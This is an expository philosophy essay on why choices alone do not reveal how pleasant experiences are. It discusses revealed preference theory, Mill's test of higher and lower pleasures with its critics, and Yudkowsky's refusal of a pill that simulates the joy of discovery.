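# Why choices do not by themselves reveal the value of experiences

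## What must be assumed to read pleasure from a choice

People often treat choices as evidence about enjoyment. A diner who orders the fish instead of the lamb presumably expects to like it more, and a family that returns to the same beach every summer presumably has a good time there. Economists have used such inferences to value goods, and software companies use them to decide what to show users.

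Suppose Ruth spends a free evening on a mathematics problem when she could have watched a film. Her choice alone doesn't show that she finds mathematics more pleasant than films. She may, but she may also have wanted the answer badly enough to put up with a dull evening. She may have expected a pleasant couple of hours and got a headache, or sat down for ten minutes and failed to stop. Or she may have thought she had already seen the film.

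### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The option a person actually takes from those open to them | Taking the bus when one could have walked |
| Preference | A person's ranking of options, all things considered | Ranking a window seat above an aisle seat, whether or not the airline offers a pick |
| Pleasure | How good an experience feels to the person having it | The warmth of a bath after a cold walk |
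| Hedonism | The view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad | Holding that a friendship improves a life only through the pleasure it brings and the pain it spares |
| Psychological hedonism | The view that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the absence of pain | Holding that a father who gets up for a crying baby ultimately wants to end his own distress |
| Decision utility | The weight an option carries in a decision, as inferred from choice | A customer pays a pound more for coffee than tea would have cost her, so coffee weighed more with her |
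| Experienced utility | How good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it | How the coffee tastes as she drinks it |

"Preference" is the word most likely to mislead. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman gives the example of Bonnie, who would have liked to go out with her friends but stayed home because she had promised to babysit. Most people would say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise. Economists would say that she preferred to stay home, because they use "preference" to cover everything that bears on the decision, including promises.

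The two kinds of hedonism are also easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* points out that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher behind classical utilitarianism, asserted both in the first two sentences of his best-known book. But they are separate claims, because someone can believe that pleasure is the only thing good for people and also believe that people spend much of their lives pursuing other things. The friend's inference about Ruth depends on the claim about what people desire, and the claim about what is good for them would not support it.

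Philosophers also disagree about whether pleasure is a feeling, a quality of feeling, or something that depends on an attitude. On Chris Heathwood's version of the attitudinal view, a sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it wants, at that moment, to be having it. Even on this view, Ruth's choice does not by itself show that she enjoyed the evening, because the desire that counts is the one she has during the evening, and she chose before it began.

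### The inference and its four assumptions

"She chose A over B, so A is more pleasant for her" follows if four things are true.

1. She cares only about her own pleasure. If Ruth also wants to know the answer, she can rank the mathematics first while expecting to enjoy the film more. Four later cases test this assumption: a scientist who refuses a pill for the joy of discovery, Freud's refusal of painkillers, experiments in which people accept discomfort to find something out, and surveys that ask separately about choice and happiness.
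2. She predicts her pleasure correctly. A man who steps under a shower that he takes to be warm, and finds it scalding, has chosen pain by mistake. John Stuart Mill tried to guard against such errors by consulting only judges who had known both pleasures. The cold-water trials and the research on house buying look for errors of this kind.
3. Her choice follows her judgement. People decide to go to bed and then stay up. The dopamine experiments and the social-media feeds bear on this.
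4. The options are the ones the observer thinks they are. Anyone who designs a program to infer values by watching people has to settle this first, along with how far people act on their judgement.

P(A) is the pleasure that A would in fact give Ruth, and F(A) is her forecast of it. If she was choosing between A and B as the friend describes them, and her choice of A followed her judgement, then she judged A at least as good as B. If she cares only about her own pleasure, that judgement means F(A) ≥ F(B). If her forecasts also rank the options correctly, then P(A) ≥ P(B). The sign is ≥ rather than > because she could have chosen A while judging the two equally good. The argument does not give the size of any difference.

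These assumptions are stronger than the inference needs. Ruth can care about things other than pleasure, as long as the two options do not differ in any of them. A choice between two flavours of ice cream is therefore fairly good evidence about taste. A choice between a mathematics problem and a film is much weaker evidence about pleasure, since Ruth may learn something from one that she would not learn from the other. In 1729 Bishop Joseph Butler listed the desire for knowledge, along with the desires for esteem and for being loved, among the passions that aim at something other than pleasure.

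A psychological hedonist can reply that Ruth wants knowledge only for the satisfaction it brings, and that a theory with one ultimate motive is simpler than a theory with many. The entry on hedonism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a determined theorist could also trace every motive to survival or self-improvement, so simplicity does not favour pleasure in particular. Defining "motivated" as "aiming at pleasure" does not help either, because the friend would then be right about Ruth by definition and would have learned nothing about her evening. The entry adds that people are weak-willed and misjudge what will please them, which are both difficulties for Bentham's bolder claim that pleasure and pain determine what people do. An observer who grants that all desire is for pleasure must therefore still defend the assumptions about follow-through and prediction.

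The assumption about options covers a good deal. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that the description of an option include "everything that matters to the agent". Hausman remarks that he has no preference between coffee and beer as such. His preference depends on whether he is having cereal at seven in the morning or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon. Ruth's friend compares only the two evenings, but Ruth may also be comparing the month that follows each, in one of which she has a solved problem to look back on. If so, she could find the mathematics less pleasant that night and still be correctly choosing the option with more pleasure in total.

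### From felt utility to revealed preference

Bentham used this inference to put prices on things that nobody sells. He said that two pleasures count as equal if a man would as soon have one as the other, and he used this to compare pleasures that money produces with pleasures that it does not. Suppose a man would as soon have ten shillings as an hour of a friend's company. The pleasure of the hour then equals the pleasure of ten shillings, so the hour can be priced at ten shillings. This requires all four assumptions, because the man's indifference has to match what he will feel.

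The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that for about a century economists largely agreed that people pursue pleasure, and took a preference for X over Y to mean that X yields more of it. Criticisms by Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 changed their minds. Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings because nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure. In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen argued for dropping quantities of utility altogether, to rid economics of psychological hedonism, though they still thought of a preference as something in a person's mind.

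The word "utility" stayed in use with a new meaning, which Hausman explains with a sheet of lined paper. A woman writes down her options, with better ones on higher lines and ties on the same line. She can do this if her ranking is complete (it covers every pair) and transitive (if she ranks x above y and y above z, she ranks x above z). She then numbers the lines in any way that gives higher lines higher numbers, and those numbers are her utilities. Ruth's mathematics could have utility 2 and the film 1, or 900 and 3, and both assignments carry the same information. Calling Ruth a utility maximiser means that she ranks no available option above the one she takes.

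In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preference through choice. A revealed preference is a ranking an observer constructs from choices alone. Samuelson's programme needs a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference: if Ruth ever picks x when y is available, then whenever she picks y from a set that contains both, she also picks x. She picks both if, over repeated evenings, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. If her choices satisfy the axiom across all sets of options, some complete and transitive ranking reproduces them all.

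In the proof, x ranks at least as high as y if Ruth ever picks x from a set containing y. The ranking is complete because she picks something from any pair. For transitivity, suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, that y ranks at least as high as z, and that she is offered all three. If she picks z, the axiom requires her to pick y too, and if she picks y, it requires her to pick x too. So x is always among her picks, and therefore ranks at least as high as z.

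Pleasure does not appear in this argument. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, preference comes first in the classical models and may have a definite content, such as a liking for whatever gives more pleasure, while in revealed preference theory choice comes first and the ranking merely represents it. An economist who applies Samuelson's theorem to Ruth gets a compact summary of her evenings but no information about how any of them felt.

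### Why choice does not settle even the preference

Two lines of criticism suggest that Samuelson's method cannot deliver preferences either, unless the observer brings in something besides choices.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences illustrates this with a dinner guest named Erna. Offered the last apple or nothing, she takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices break the weak axiom because she is too polite to take the last piece of fruit. The apple would presumably taste the same either way, so her refusal provides hardly any evidence of how much she enjoys apples.

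A defender of the axiom can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple with an orange left over" as different options, but the same move could make any behaviour consistent. Hausman considers a man who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two options, his preferences are no longer circular. The philosopher John Broome therefore proposed that outcomes count as different only where the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This rule seems sensible, but an observer who applies it relies on a view about what is worth caring about that did not come from the choices.

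The other criticism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is alive and he could elope with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd. Hausman concludes that an observer can infer preferences from choices only with premises about what the chooser believes. He had made this case earlier in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000), where he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and urged economists to abandon it.

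Less dramatic cases show the same dependence. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who has just watched a coin land heads six times. He arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads; after six tails he arranges the reverse. If he wrongly believes that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely, he is assigning blueberries to the outcome he expects, so he likes them better. If he just enjoys betting on a change, the same behaviour doesn't show which berries he prefers. Hausman mentions a study in Kenya that used what people would pay to protect their water sources to calculate what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. That calculation is reliable only if its assumptions about what those parents believed causes diarrhoea are correct.

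Some economists defend revealed preference by saying that they use "preference" as a technical term for a pattern in choices, so Romeo's case is no objection. Hausman replies that they do not use the word only in that sense. When Donald Trump won in 2016, shares in private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down, rose sharply. Economists explain the rise by what investors believed and by their wish for higher returns, which investors cannot choose directly. *Principle of Revealed Preference (2008)* likewise notes that people have preferences where they have no choice, such as a liking for one season over another. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has suggested letting the chooser's beliefs define the options. Hausman answers that an observer would then need to know those beliefs just to say what the person chose.

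*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends the mentalist view that preferences are real phenomena behind behaviour, on a par with unobservables in physics such as electrons, against the behaviourist view that they are redescriptions of behaviour. Hausman's argument against defining preference by choice is persuasive, but observers can still infer preferences from behaviour, as they ordinarily do, provided they state the beliefs they attribute to the chooser. Many economists who speak of revealed preference mean only this kind of inference.

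### From behaviour to values, and from values to feelings

Ruth's friend has therefore first inferred what she values from what she did, which requires that her options were the ones he had in mind and that she acted on her judgement. He has then inferred what she feels from what she values, which requires that she cares only about her own pleasure and forecasts it correctly. The first inference depends on her beliefs about what the options are, and the second on her beliefs about what they will feel like.

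The word "utility" has made the two steps look like one. Bentham in effect treated an option's weight in a decision and the pleasure it brought as the same quantity. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues later distinguished them, calling the first decision utility and the second experienced utility.

In Bonnie's case, the first step, from choice to preference, succeeds, but the second, from preference to pleasure, fails. An observer can correctly infer that she ranked babysitting above going out, in the economist's sense, but would be wrong to add that she had more fun. The reverse also happens. A man on a diet decides against the cake and eats it anyway. An observer would be wrong to infer that he values the cake above the diet, though he may have enjoyed eating it. Behaviourists avoid the first step by using "preference" as a name for the behaviour, but they must still justify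 inferring feeling from behaviour.

Watching Ruth choose between a problem and a film for a hundred more evenings would not help much, because she could make the same choices whether she finds mathematics fun or would rather find something out than have fun. The friend would learn more by offering her the enjoyment without the answer, or the answer without the work. The friend could also ask Ruth what the evening was like. A behaviourist can count her reply as more behaviour, but it is evidence about her pleasure only if she is reporting her experience with some accuracy.

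## Mill's judges who have known both pleasures

Ruth's friend could also ask people who love both mathematics and films which they would rather keep. Mill proposed a test of this kind in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He was defending the view that actions are right in proportion to how much they promote happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics complained that a theory with no higher aim than pleasure was fit only for swine.

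Bentham ranked pastimes by how much pleasure they gave. *Higher and Lower Pleasures* (Gibbs, 1986) quotes him as writing that push-pin, a children's game, is "of equal value with the arts and sciences of music and poetry", and is more valuable if it gives more pleasure. His followers could still rank poetry above push-pin because its pleasures last longer or cost less. Mill thought these arguments were sound but wanted a stronger one. He held that some kinds of pleasure are better in themselves, whatever their amount, and he relied on experienced judges to say which.

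### The test and its verdict

The test has four steps.

1. Take two pleasures and find people who have experienced both and can still enjoy both. These are the competent judges.
2. Find out which pleasure they prefer, setting aside any feeling that they have a moral duty to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them have a decided preference for one, it is the more desirable pleasure.
4. If they prefer it while knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that their nature is capable of, it is superior in quality, by so much that quantity hardly matters.

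Mill also expects the judges to habitually observe their own minds, and if they disagree, the majority decides. He strictly requires experience of both sides. Schaupp (2013), in *Books before Chocolate?*, considers deaf people who regard deafness and sign language as part of a culture that one might prefer to hearing life. She thinks Mill would dismiss their view because they have not experienced both. Someone who lost her hearing at thirty would presumably qualify as a judge, and she might disagree with Mill.

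A decided preference is different from a single choice. Mill grants that people ruin their health with indulgences while knowing that health is the greater good. In chapter 4 he adds that people keep doing things from habit after they stop wanting them. He cares about what a judge would prefer "knowingly and calmly", so he could not have accepted Samuelson's proposal to define preference through choice.

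Mill considers the verdict beyond question. No intelligent person would agree to become a fool, he says, even if she were convinced that the fool is more satisfied with his life. He mentions pride and the love of liberty, power and excitement as possible explanations, but thinks the motive is best called a "sense of dignity". He denies that the judges are giving up happiness, because happiness and contentment are different things. A creature with few capacities is easy to satisfy, while a more gifted one will always find its happiness imperfect but would still not change places. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied".

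Gibbs points out that Plato made much the same argument in the ninth book of the *Republic*. Plato says the wise have experienced every kind of pleasure, so only their opinion counts, and they favour the pleasures of the mind.

### What Mill's conditions rule out

These conditions prevent many of the errors an observer can make when inferring pleasure from a choice. A judge who has sat through fifty operas and remembers them accurately is unlikely to be badly wrong about how the next one will feel. Mill discounts temptation and habit, so he does not have to assume that people always act on their judgement.

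Mill does much less to address the assumption that people care only about their own pleasure. He excludes preferences based on moral obligation, so Bonnie, who babysat because she had promised to, could not be a judge of the pleasures of babysitting. He also says in a later passage that the comparison should leave out consequences, which would exclude a student who does mathematics only to pass an examination. But a judge may want to understand something for its own sake, or care what sort of person she is, and the test does not exclude those motives. Dignity, which Mill offers as the explanation for the judges' preference, seems to be one of them.

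### Better pleasures or better activities

Suppose that Ruth and Karim both enjoy mathematics and films, and that both would choose to keep mathematics over films even though it leaves them more frustrated. Ruth finds being absorbed in mathematics delightful enough to make up for the frustration. Karim finds films more delightful, but he thinks that understanding a proof is worth more than a delightful evening. Mill would count both choices as votes for mathematics as the better pleasure, although Karim did not choose it for that reason.

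The clause about discontent makes this problem worse. Mill includes it to show how strongly the judges feel, but we would also expect people to put up with discontent if they wanted something besides a pleasant life. The experience machine, a thought experiment in the next section, separates the two motives by offering the feelings without the activity.

Mill's early critics questioned whether a hedonist could rank pleasures by kind. Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, quotes T. H. Green, who accepted that pleasures differ in kind, as Plato and Aristotle had said, but asked how that difference could make one pleasure better than another for someone who measures all goodness by pleasure. F. H. Bradley argued that if "higher" pleasures are those that contain or lead to more pleasure, the theory still ranks pleasures by quantity, and the words "higher" and "lower" add only confusion.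 G. E. Moore also thought the distinction incompatible with hedonism.

D. D. Raphael later tried to derive Bradley's result from Mill's own premises, in an argument that Gibbs sets out. To prefer one thing to another is to desire it more strongly, which Mill equates with finding it more pleasant. Being more pleasant is a matter of quantity, so the judges' preferences reflect only the quantity of pleasure, not its quality. Gibbs replies that Mill would distinguish a pleasure's value as a pleasure from its amount, since value can come in degrees without being an amount of anything. He calls Mill's claim intelligible "even if unconvincing".

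Raphael's conclusion would be a problem for Mill, but it would suit Ruth's friend. If the judges prefer mathematics because it is more pleasant, their preference is good evidence about pleasure, and Mill has to give up only his separate notion of quality. Judges like Karim are the difficulty for the friend's view.

Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1991 that Mill's judges are in Karim's position. In a sentence that Schaupp quotes, she says they make a "nonhedonic value judgment", ranking the pleasures of some faculties above others because they judge them more dignified. She defends such judgements, and on her reading the judges may be excellent guides to what is worth doing, but they are not saying which activity feels better.

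Mill replies that a sense of dignity is an essential part of happiness for people who have it strongly, so they would be unhappy if they went against it. That seems right about a proud woman who has to spend her days on silly work, but it does not cover the exchange Mill describes, in which she becomes a fool. On Mill's account, a fool knows only his own side of the question, so she would not miss what she had lost. The thought of the change may horrify her now, but that horror would not be part of the fool's life. Mill can rightly add that she would lose the pleasures of thinking, but he would then have to justify her refusal by those pleasures, without appealing to her dignity.

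### The car dealer and the fairy godmother

Hauskeller agrees with the early critics and adds his own arguments. He objects that "quality" in Mill is only a placeholder. Someone who says one car is of higher quality than another can explain that it lasts longer or handles better. Mill's only explanation of what makes an intellectual pleasure better is that people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure prefer it.

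Hauskeller compares this with asking a car dealer which car is best. The dealer may not answer honestly, so a buyer might look at what the dealer drives instead, and might well end up with a decent car. But the dealer drives the car because it is good, not the other way around, and the buyer still doesn't know what is good about it.

As Hauskeller's story shows, a buyer can benefit from an expert's choice without understanding it, so the test can be useful even without an explanation of the judges' preference. But dealers also choose cars for reasons that don't matter to the buyer. If this dealer drives a large saloon to impress his customers, his choice is weak evidence of how well it handles. Similarly, whether the judges' preference is evidence about pleasure depends on why they have it, and Mill's favoured explanation is dignity.

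Hauskeller next asks whether people do prefer the higher pleasures. He takes a decided preference to be one that a person acts on whenever she can. Someone who loves Mozart will still sometimes choose sex over *The Magic Flute*, depending on how long it has been since she last enjoyed either and whether she has already paid for the tickets. He remarks that if people always preferred intellectual pleasures, most of them would never have sex, since there is always a good book to read.

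This reads Mill too quickly, because Mill denies that people always do what they prefer. But weakness of will does not explain all of Hauskeller's cases. Gibbs observes that a very hungry person would rather have a good meal than read a novel, and that this is not weakness. He compares "Which pleasure is preferable?" with "Which is more useful, a pocket-knife or the ability to speak French?" The answer to the second question depends on whether one lives in Paris or alone on an island. Gibbs thinks it more plausible that mental pleasures are preferable when everything else is equal. Even then, he says, a keen theatregoer and athlete may be unable to choose between a fine play and a fine afternoon's sport.

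A defender can say that Mill meant whole ways of life rather than single evenings. Hauskeller imagines a fairy godmother who offers him endless sexual pleasure if he never reads another book. He would refuse. If she then offered him every book ever written, and time to read them, in exchange for giving up all bodily pleasure, he would almost certainly refuse that too. His refusals show only that he wants some of each. If refusing to give up one pleasure for any amount of another showed that the first was superior, books and bodily pleasures would each be superior to the other.

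Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, accepts this point about variety but denies that it damages the test. The godmother's first offer compares a life with both pleasures to a life with more of one and none of the other, whereas a proper test would compare some amount of reading with some amount of sex. Saunders admits that Mill specified the comparison carelessly and was perhaps mistaken to move from comparing pleasures to comparing ways of living. This concession matters because Mill's famous examples of the fool and the pig compare lives.

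### Choosing the judges

Many people who have known both kinds of pleasure end up spending their time on the lower kind. Mill replies that they can no longer enjoy the higher kind. The capacity for nobler feelings is a "very tender plant", and in most young people it dies when their work and company give it no exercise. People who have lost the capacity are not competent judges, so their preferences don't count.

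Hauskeller calls this circular. Mill relies on competent judges to determine which pleasures are higher, but the only sign of competence Hauskeller can find in Mill is a preference for the higher pleasures, so judges chosen this way could never favor the lower ones.

Mill's test is circular if a judge's preference is the only sign of his competence, but there can be other signs. Suppose a man who used to love the theatre now watches television every night, and a friend takes him to a play. If he is bored, Mill is probably right that he has lost the capacity for the higher pleasure. If he is moved to tears and still calmly prefers television the next evening, he is a competent judge whose preference counts against Mill's view. Mill doubts that any such person has ever existed, but he offers no evidence for this.

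To break the circle in this way, an observer must find out, without relying on the man's preference, whether he enjoys the play. An observer who can do that could also try to compare his enjoyment of the play with his enjoyment of the television, and would then have less need to know which he prefers.

Hauskeller also finds it strange that Mill lets a majority decide. He asks how the judges could disagree once the incompetent ones have been excluded. This objection is weaker, because competent judges can disagree. Gibbs compares Mill's judges with the panels that mark musicians and athletes for artistic impression, and experts on such panels disagree without being incompetent. But if Mill's judges disagree, it is hard to see why the majority's verdict should be final, as Mill says it is.

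### What Mill took for granted

Schaupp argues that Mill treats the preference for higher pleasures as an empirical matter but relies on inconclusive evidence. She says that if the evidence fails, his claim that these pleasures are of higher quality fails too. Mill doesn't report any investigation of the preference. He calls it an "unquestionable fact" and supports it with trades he expects his readers to refuse. Readers who refuse may be protecting the variety in their lives, as Schaupp also notes, or their dignity.

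Saunders replies that Mill was trying to show that a hedonist could accept that poetry is better than push-pin, not to prove that people prefer the higher pleasures. Mill's opponents already believed that poetry was better, and he granted them this premise. Their complaint was that a hedonist could not say so. Saunders compares this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion, which should not be criticised for failing to prove that the foetus is a person, because it begins by granting that premise.

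Saunders applies the same reasoning to the step about "any quantity". Mill says that *if* judges would not give up one pleasure for any amount of another, the first is far superior in quality. He does not have to claim that many pairs of pleasures are like this, or that sex is a lower pleasure than opera. The judges decide that, and their answer may depend on the kind of sex.

This is a good defence of Mill against the charge of failing to prove his premise, but it is less useful to anyone who hopes to learn about pleasure from preference. Mill and his opponents could agree that experienced people prefer poetry while disagreeing about whether they prefer it as a pleasure. Saunders recognises that some of the opponents probably valued achievement independently of any pleasure it brought, and he looks to chapter 4 for a reply to them.

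### Less wine, but better

The defenders first need to show that a pleasure can be better without being greater. Christoph Schmidt-Petri and Saunders both use wine as an example. Saunders imagines a drinker who, other things being equal, always prefers more wine to less. If he chooses 125 ml of wine X over 250 ml of wine Y, he must think X is the better wine.

Saunders describes quality as value per unit of quantity. If the value of a glass of wine is the wine's quality, *q*, multiplied by the glass's volume, then the drinker's choice means that 125 × *q*(X) is at least 250 × *q*(Y), so he rates X at least twice as highly per millilitre. He might still prefer a whole bottle of Y to a sip of X, because quality and quantity trade off against each other.

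In Saunders's second example, a committee compares the publications of two philosophers. A dean concludes that Alpha has the better record because Alpha has published twelve papers and Beta eight. When someone objects, the dean counts words instead, which still measures quantity. Edmund Gettier published one important paper, in 1963, and nothing else of note. A committee might reasonably prefer to him someone with many papers nearly as good, but it would not prefer someone whose papers were at the level of an average undergraduate's, however many there were.

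These examples show that it is coherent to care about quality as well as quantity, but not that the judges' preference concerns the quality of a pleasure. Saunders stipulates that his drinker cares only about wine, and acknowledges that real drinkers care about other things too. If the drinker took the smaller glass because his late father had made the wine, we could not infer from his choice that it tasted better. Applying the example to Mill's judges would require stipulating that they care only about pleasure, which is the assumption in dispute.

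Hauskeller reports a bolder reading of Mill by Jonathan Riley, on which a higher pleasure is infinitely more pleasant than a lower one, so even the smallest amount of it gives more pleasure than any finite amount of the lower. If this were true, Karim would be wrong about himself, or at least unusual. The judges would refuse every exchange because no amount of the lower pleasure could match what they would lose.

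Hauskeller doubts that anyone knows what "infinitely more pleasant" means. Riley explains that the higher pleasure is infinitely more intense but need not feel anything like an ordinary increase in intensity. Hauskeller takes this to mean that it does not feel more intense at all, so "more intense" is just another way of saying "more valuable". The judges' behaviour cannot support Riley's claim, because people have many reasons for refusing to trade one thing for any amount of another. Most people would not betray a friend for any number of good dinners, but it would be odd to conclude that loyalty is an infinitely intense pleasure.

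Riley's reading also has awkward consequences for ordinary lives. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, adapts an example from Anderson to compare three lives. The first is full of books but has no dessert, the second is full of dessert but has no books, and the third has slightly fewer books than the first and as much dessert as the second. Most people would choose the third. If books were infinitely better than dessert, they should choose the first, because no amount of dessert could make up for even a small loss of reading.

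Beaumont thinks Mill can avoid this result. He notes that Mill speaks of any quantity "which their nature is capable of", and a person can fit only so much pleasure into one life. The passage therefore requires the higher pleasure to outweigh a lifetime of the lower one, but not an infinite amount. He adds that Mill may be ranking the enjoyment of whole ways of living. Someone who can enjoy both reading and dessert has a more enjoyable way of living than someone who can enjoy only dessert, and she can divide her time between the two pleasures as she likes.

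This doctrine is more plausible than Riley's and fits Mill's examples of the pig and the fool, but it makes the judges' task harder. A judge may have enjoyed both books and dessert, but she has never lived as a pig. If the judges must compare entire ways of living, hardly anyone has experienced both, and the test loses the first-hand knowledge that was its main advantage over guessing.

### Whatever people desire for itself

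The most direct reply to the objection about Karim is in Chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says that people desire many things for their own sakes, including music, health and virtue. People may even come to want money for itself because they associate it with what it buys, though it is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. Mill holds that whatever a person desires for its own sake has become part of her happiness.

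Saunders reads Mill as willing to call anything that a person values as an end a part of happiness, and any part of happiness a pleasure. On this reading, because Karim wants to understand proofs for the sake of understanding them, understanding is part of his happiness, and he is choosing the happier life when he chooses mathematics.

If this is a definition, it makes the objection impossible to state, but Ruth's friend learns as little about her evening from it as from defining every motive as a desire for pleasure. The section on Freud examines serious proposals to define pleasure partly by preference, but these concern what a person wants her experience to be like while she is having it.

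Mill presents his claim as a question of fact rather than a definition, to be settled by practised self-observation and by observing others. He predicts that this evidence will show that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact, and that we can desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant we find the idea of it.

People sometimes discover that two names refer to one thing, as astronomers did when they learned that the morning star and the evening star are the same planet. But the astronomers could observe each one separately. To discover that desire and pleasure are the same, Mill would need a way to recognise pleasure that did not already rely on desire. He would also have to explain why Karim, who has observed himself, reports that he desires mathematics more but enjoys films more. Mill can tell Karim to look harder, but if no report could count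 against the claim, it is a definition after all.

Mill's wording raises a further problem, because he says that people desire a thing in proportion as the *idea* of it is pleasant. A man can take great pleasure in the idea of a camping holiday and be miserable in the tent. Experience may correct his ideas about camping, but some desires concern things that the person will never feel. A woman who leaves her house to her niece may enjoy the thought of the niece living there. That pleasure explains the bequest, but she will be dead when the niece lives there and will not experience it.

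A more modest version of Mill's claim does bear on experience. He says that people who desire virtue for itself do so because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure, the consciousness of lacking it is a pain, or both. Many mathematicians would probably say something similar about understanding. If Karim is glad for weeks afterwards that he understood the proof, an observer who counted only his pleasure that evening would underestimate the total. But he may be glad because he had wanted to understand it, and then his pleasure depends on a desire for something other than pleasure. His gladness also may not outweigh the better evenings he would have had at the cinema.

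So chapter 4 answers the objection only if Mill's psychological claim is true, and he gives little reason to think it is.

### Finding value and conferring it

The discussion so far has treated the judges as witnesses who may be right or wrong about which pleasure is better. But Mill introduces the test as the "one possible answer" to the question of what makes one pleasure more valuable than another, which suggests another reading, that the judges' preference itself makes it more valuable. According to Saunders, Elijah Millgram read Mill this way in 2000.

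On the evidential reading, the preferences of Mill's judges are like an opinion poll, which is evidence of how much support a candidate has and may be wrong. On Millgram's constitutive reading, they are like an election, which makes the candidate mayor. It would be confused to say that the voters had miscounted their own support for her.

Millgram's reading explains why Mill says that there can be no appeal from the verdict. It also avoids Hauskeller's complaint about the placeholder, because the judges would have nothing further to detect. Gibbs rejects this reading because, if a pleasure's quality consisted in the judges' agreement, a judge could learn the quality of her own pleasures only by finding out what the others had decided. He compares her to a citizen who could not decide how to vote until she had heard the result.

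Mill's conditions also fit the evidential reading better, since requiring experience and careful self-observation makes sense if there is something to observe. Hauskeller and Saunders both accept this reading because the judges' preference does not make a pleasure valuable, just as a car dealer's choice does not make a car good.

The constitutive reading would not help Ruth's friend anyway. If Karim and his fellow judges made mathematics the better pleasure by preferring it, it would be better whether or not it felt better, and his evenings would be as frustrating as before. On the evidential reading, we could at least learn about feelings from the verdict, but only to the extent that the judges are responding to feelings.

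Mill's last defence is that there is nobody else to ask. Even on questions of quantity, he says, only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper. That is a good reason to consult them, but his test relies on which experience they prefer, and they may prefer the sharper pain. A woman who has had both can say that childbirth hurt more than toothache, and that she would still rather go through childbirth again than have another toothache.

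## The scientist who refuses a pill for the joy of discovery

Mill's judges compare pleasures that come with activities. Karim's motives would be clearer if someone offered him the delight of understanding a proof without the proof. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, describes a conversation about such an offer. The futurist Greg Stock had argued in a talk that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real scientific work could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take them. Stock seemed surprised by this answer, and his reaction surprised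 Yudkowsky.

Stock reasoned from pleasure to choice, the reverse of Ruth's friend, but both assumed that people care only about their own pleasure. Yudkowsky accepted Stock's claim about the fun and still refused the pill, so they disagreed only about that assumption.

Yudkowsky thinks pleasure matters. He says he would not value a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever sees them. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it. The pill supplies the joy without the discovery. He would also refuse to live among simulated people even if he could take another pill to forget that they were simulated, so he is not just afraid of finding out that he has been fooled.

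### The film and the pill

Let *h* be the pleasure Karim gets from an evening, *k* the knowledge he gains, and *w* the weight he gives a unit of knowledge relative to a unit of pleasure. He ranks evenings by *h* + *wk*, and his *w* is 1. Suppose Ruth cares only about pleasure, so her *w* is 0, and she enjoys research more than Karim does.

| Evening | Pleasure for Karim | Knowledge | Karim's total | Pleasure for Ruth, and her total |
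|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Film | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Pill | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Ruth and Karim both choose research over the film. Research gives Ruth a more pleasant evening than the film would have, but it gives Karim a less pleasant one. An observer who sees only this choice cannot tell them apart. He can if they are also offered the pill, because Ruth takes it (8 is more than 7) and Karim continues his research (9 is more than 8).

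Karim's refusal shows that *h* + *wk* for research is greater than 8, but not how pleasant research is. With *w* at 1, he would also refuse if research gave him 7.5 units of pleasure and 1 of knowledge, or if it made him miserable, at −1, and gave him 10 of knowledge. An observer who knew that *w* was 1 and *k* was 5 could work out that *h* was more than 3, but could not learn *w* or *k* from the refusal.

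Although refusing the pill is evidence that a person cares about something besides pleasure, taking it is not evidence that she cares only about pleasure. Leila gets the same pleasure and knowledge from each evening as Karim, but her *w* is 0.6. Research is worth 4 + 3 = 7 to her, which is more than the film and less than the pill. She makes the same two choices as Ruth, even though she cares about knowledge and gets more pleasure from films than from research. Anyone with Karim's levels of pleasure and knowledge and a *w* between 0.4 and 0.8 would do the same.

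The formula simplifies Yudkowsky's view by adding the two values. It gives a joyless discovery (*h* = 0, *k* = 5) a value of 5, whereas he thinks knowledge counts in full only if someone enjoys it. The pill cannot test whether joyless knowledge counts in full, because it offers no knowledge. An observer could instead offer a choice between a joyless discovery and a dull film worth 3. Karim would choose the discovery, while someone who gave no weight to knowledge that nobody enjoyed would choose the film.

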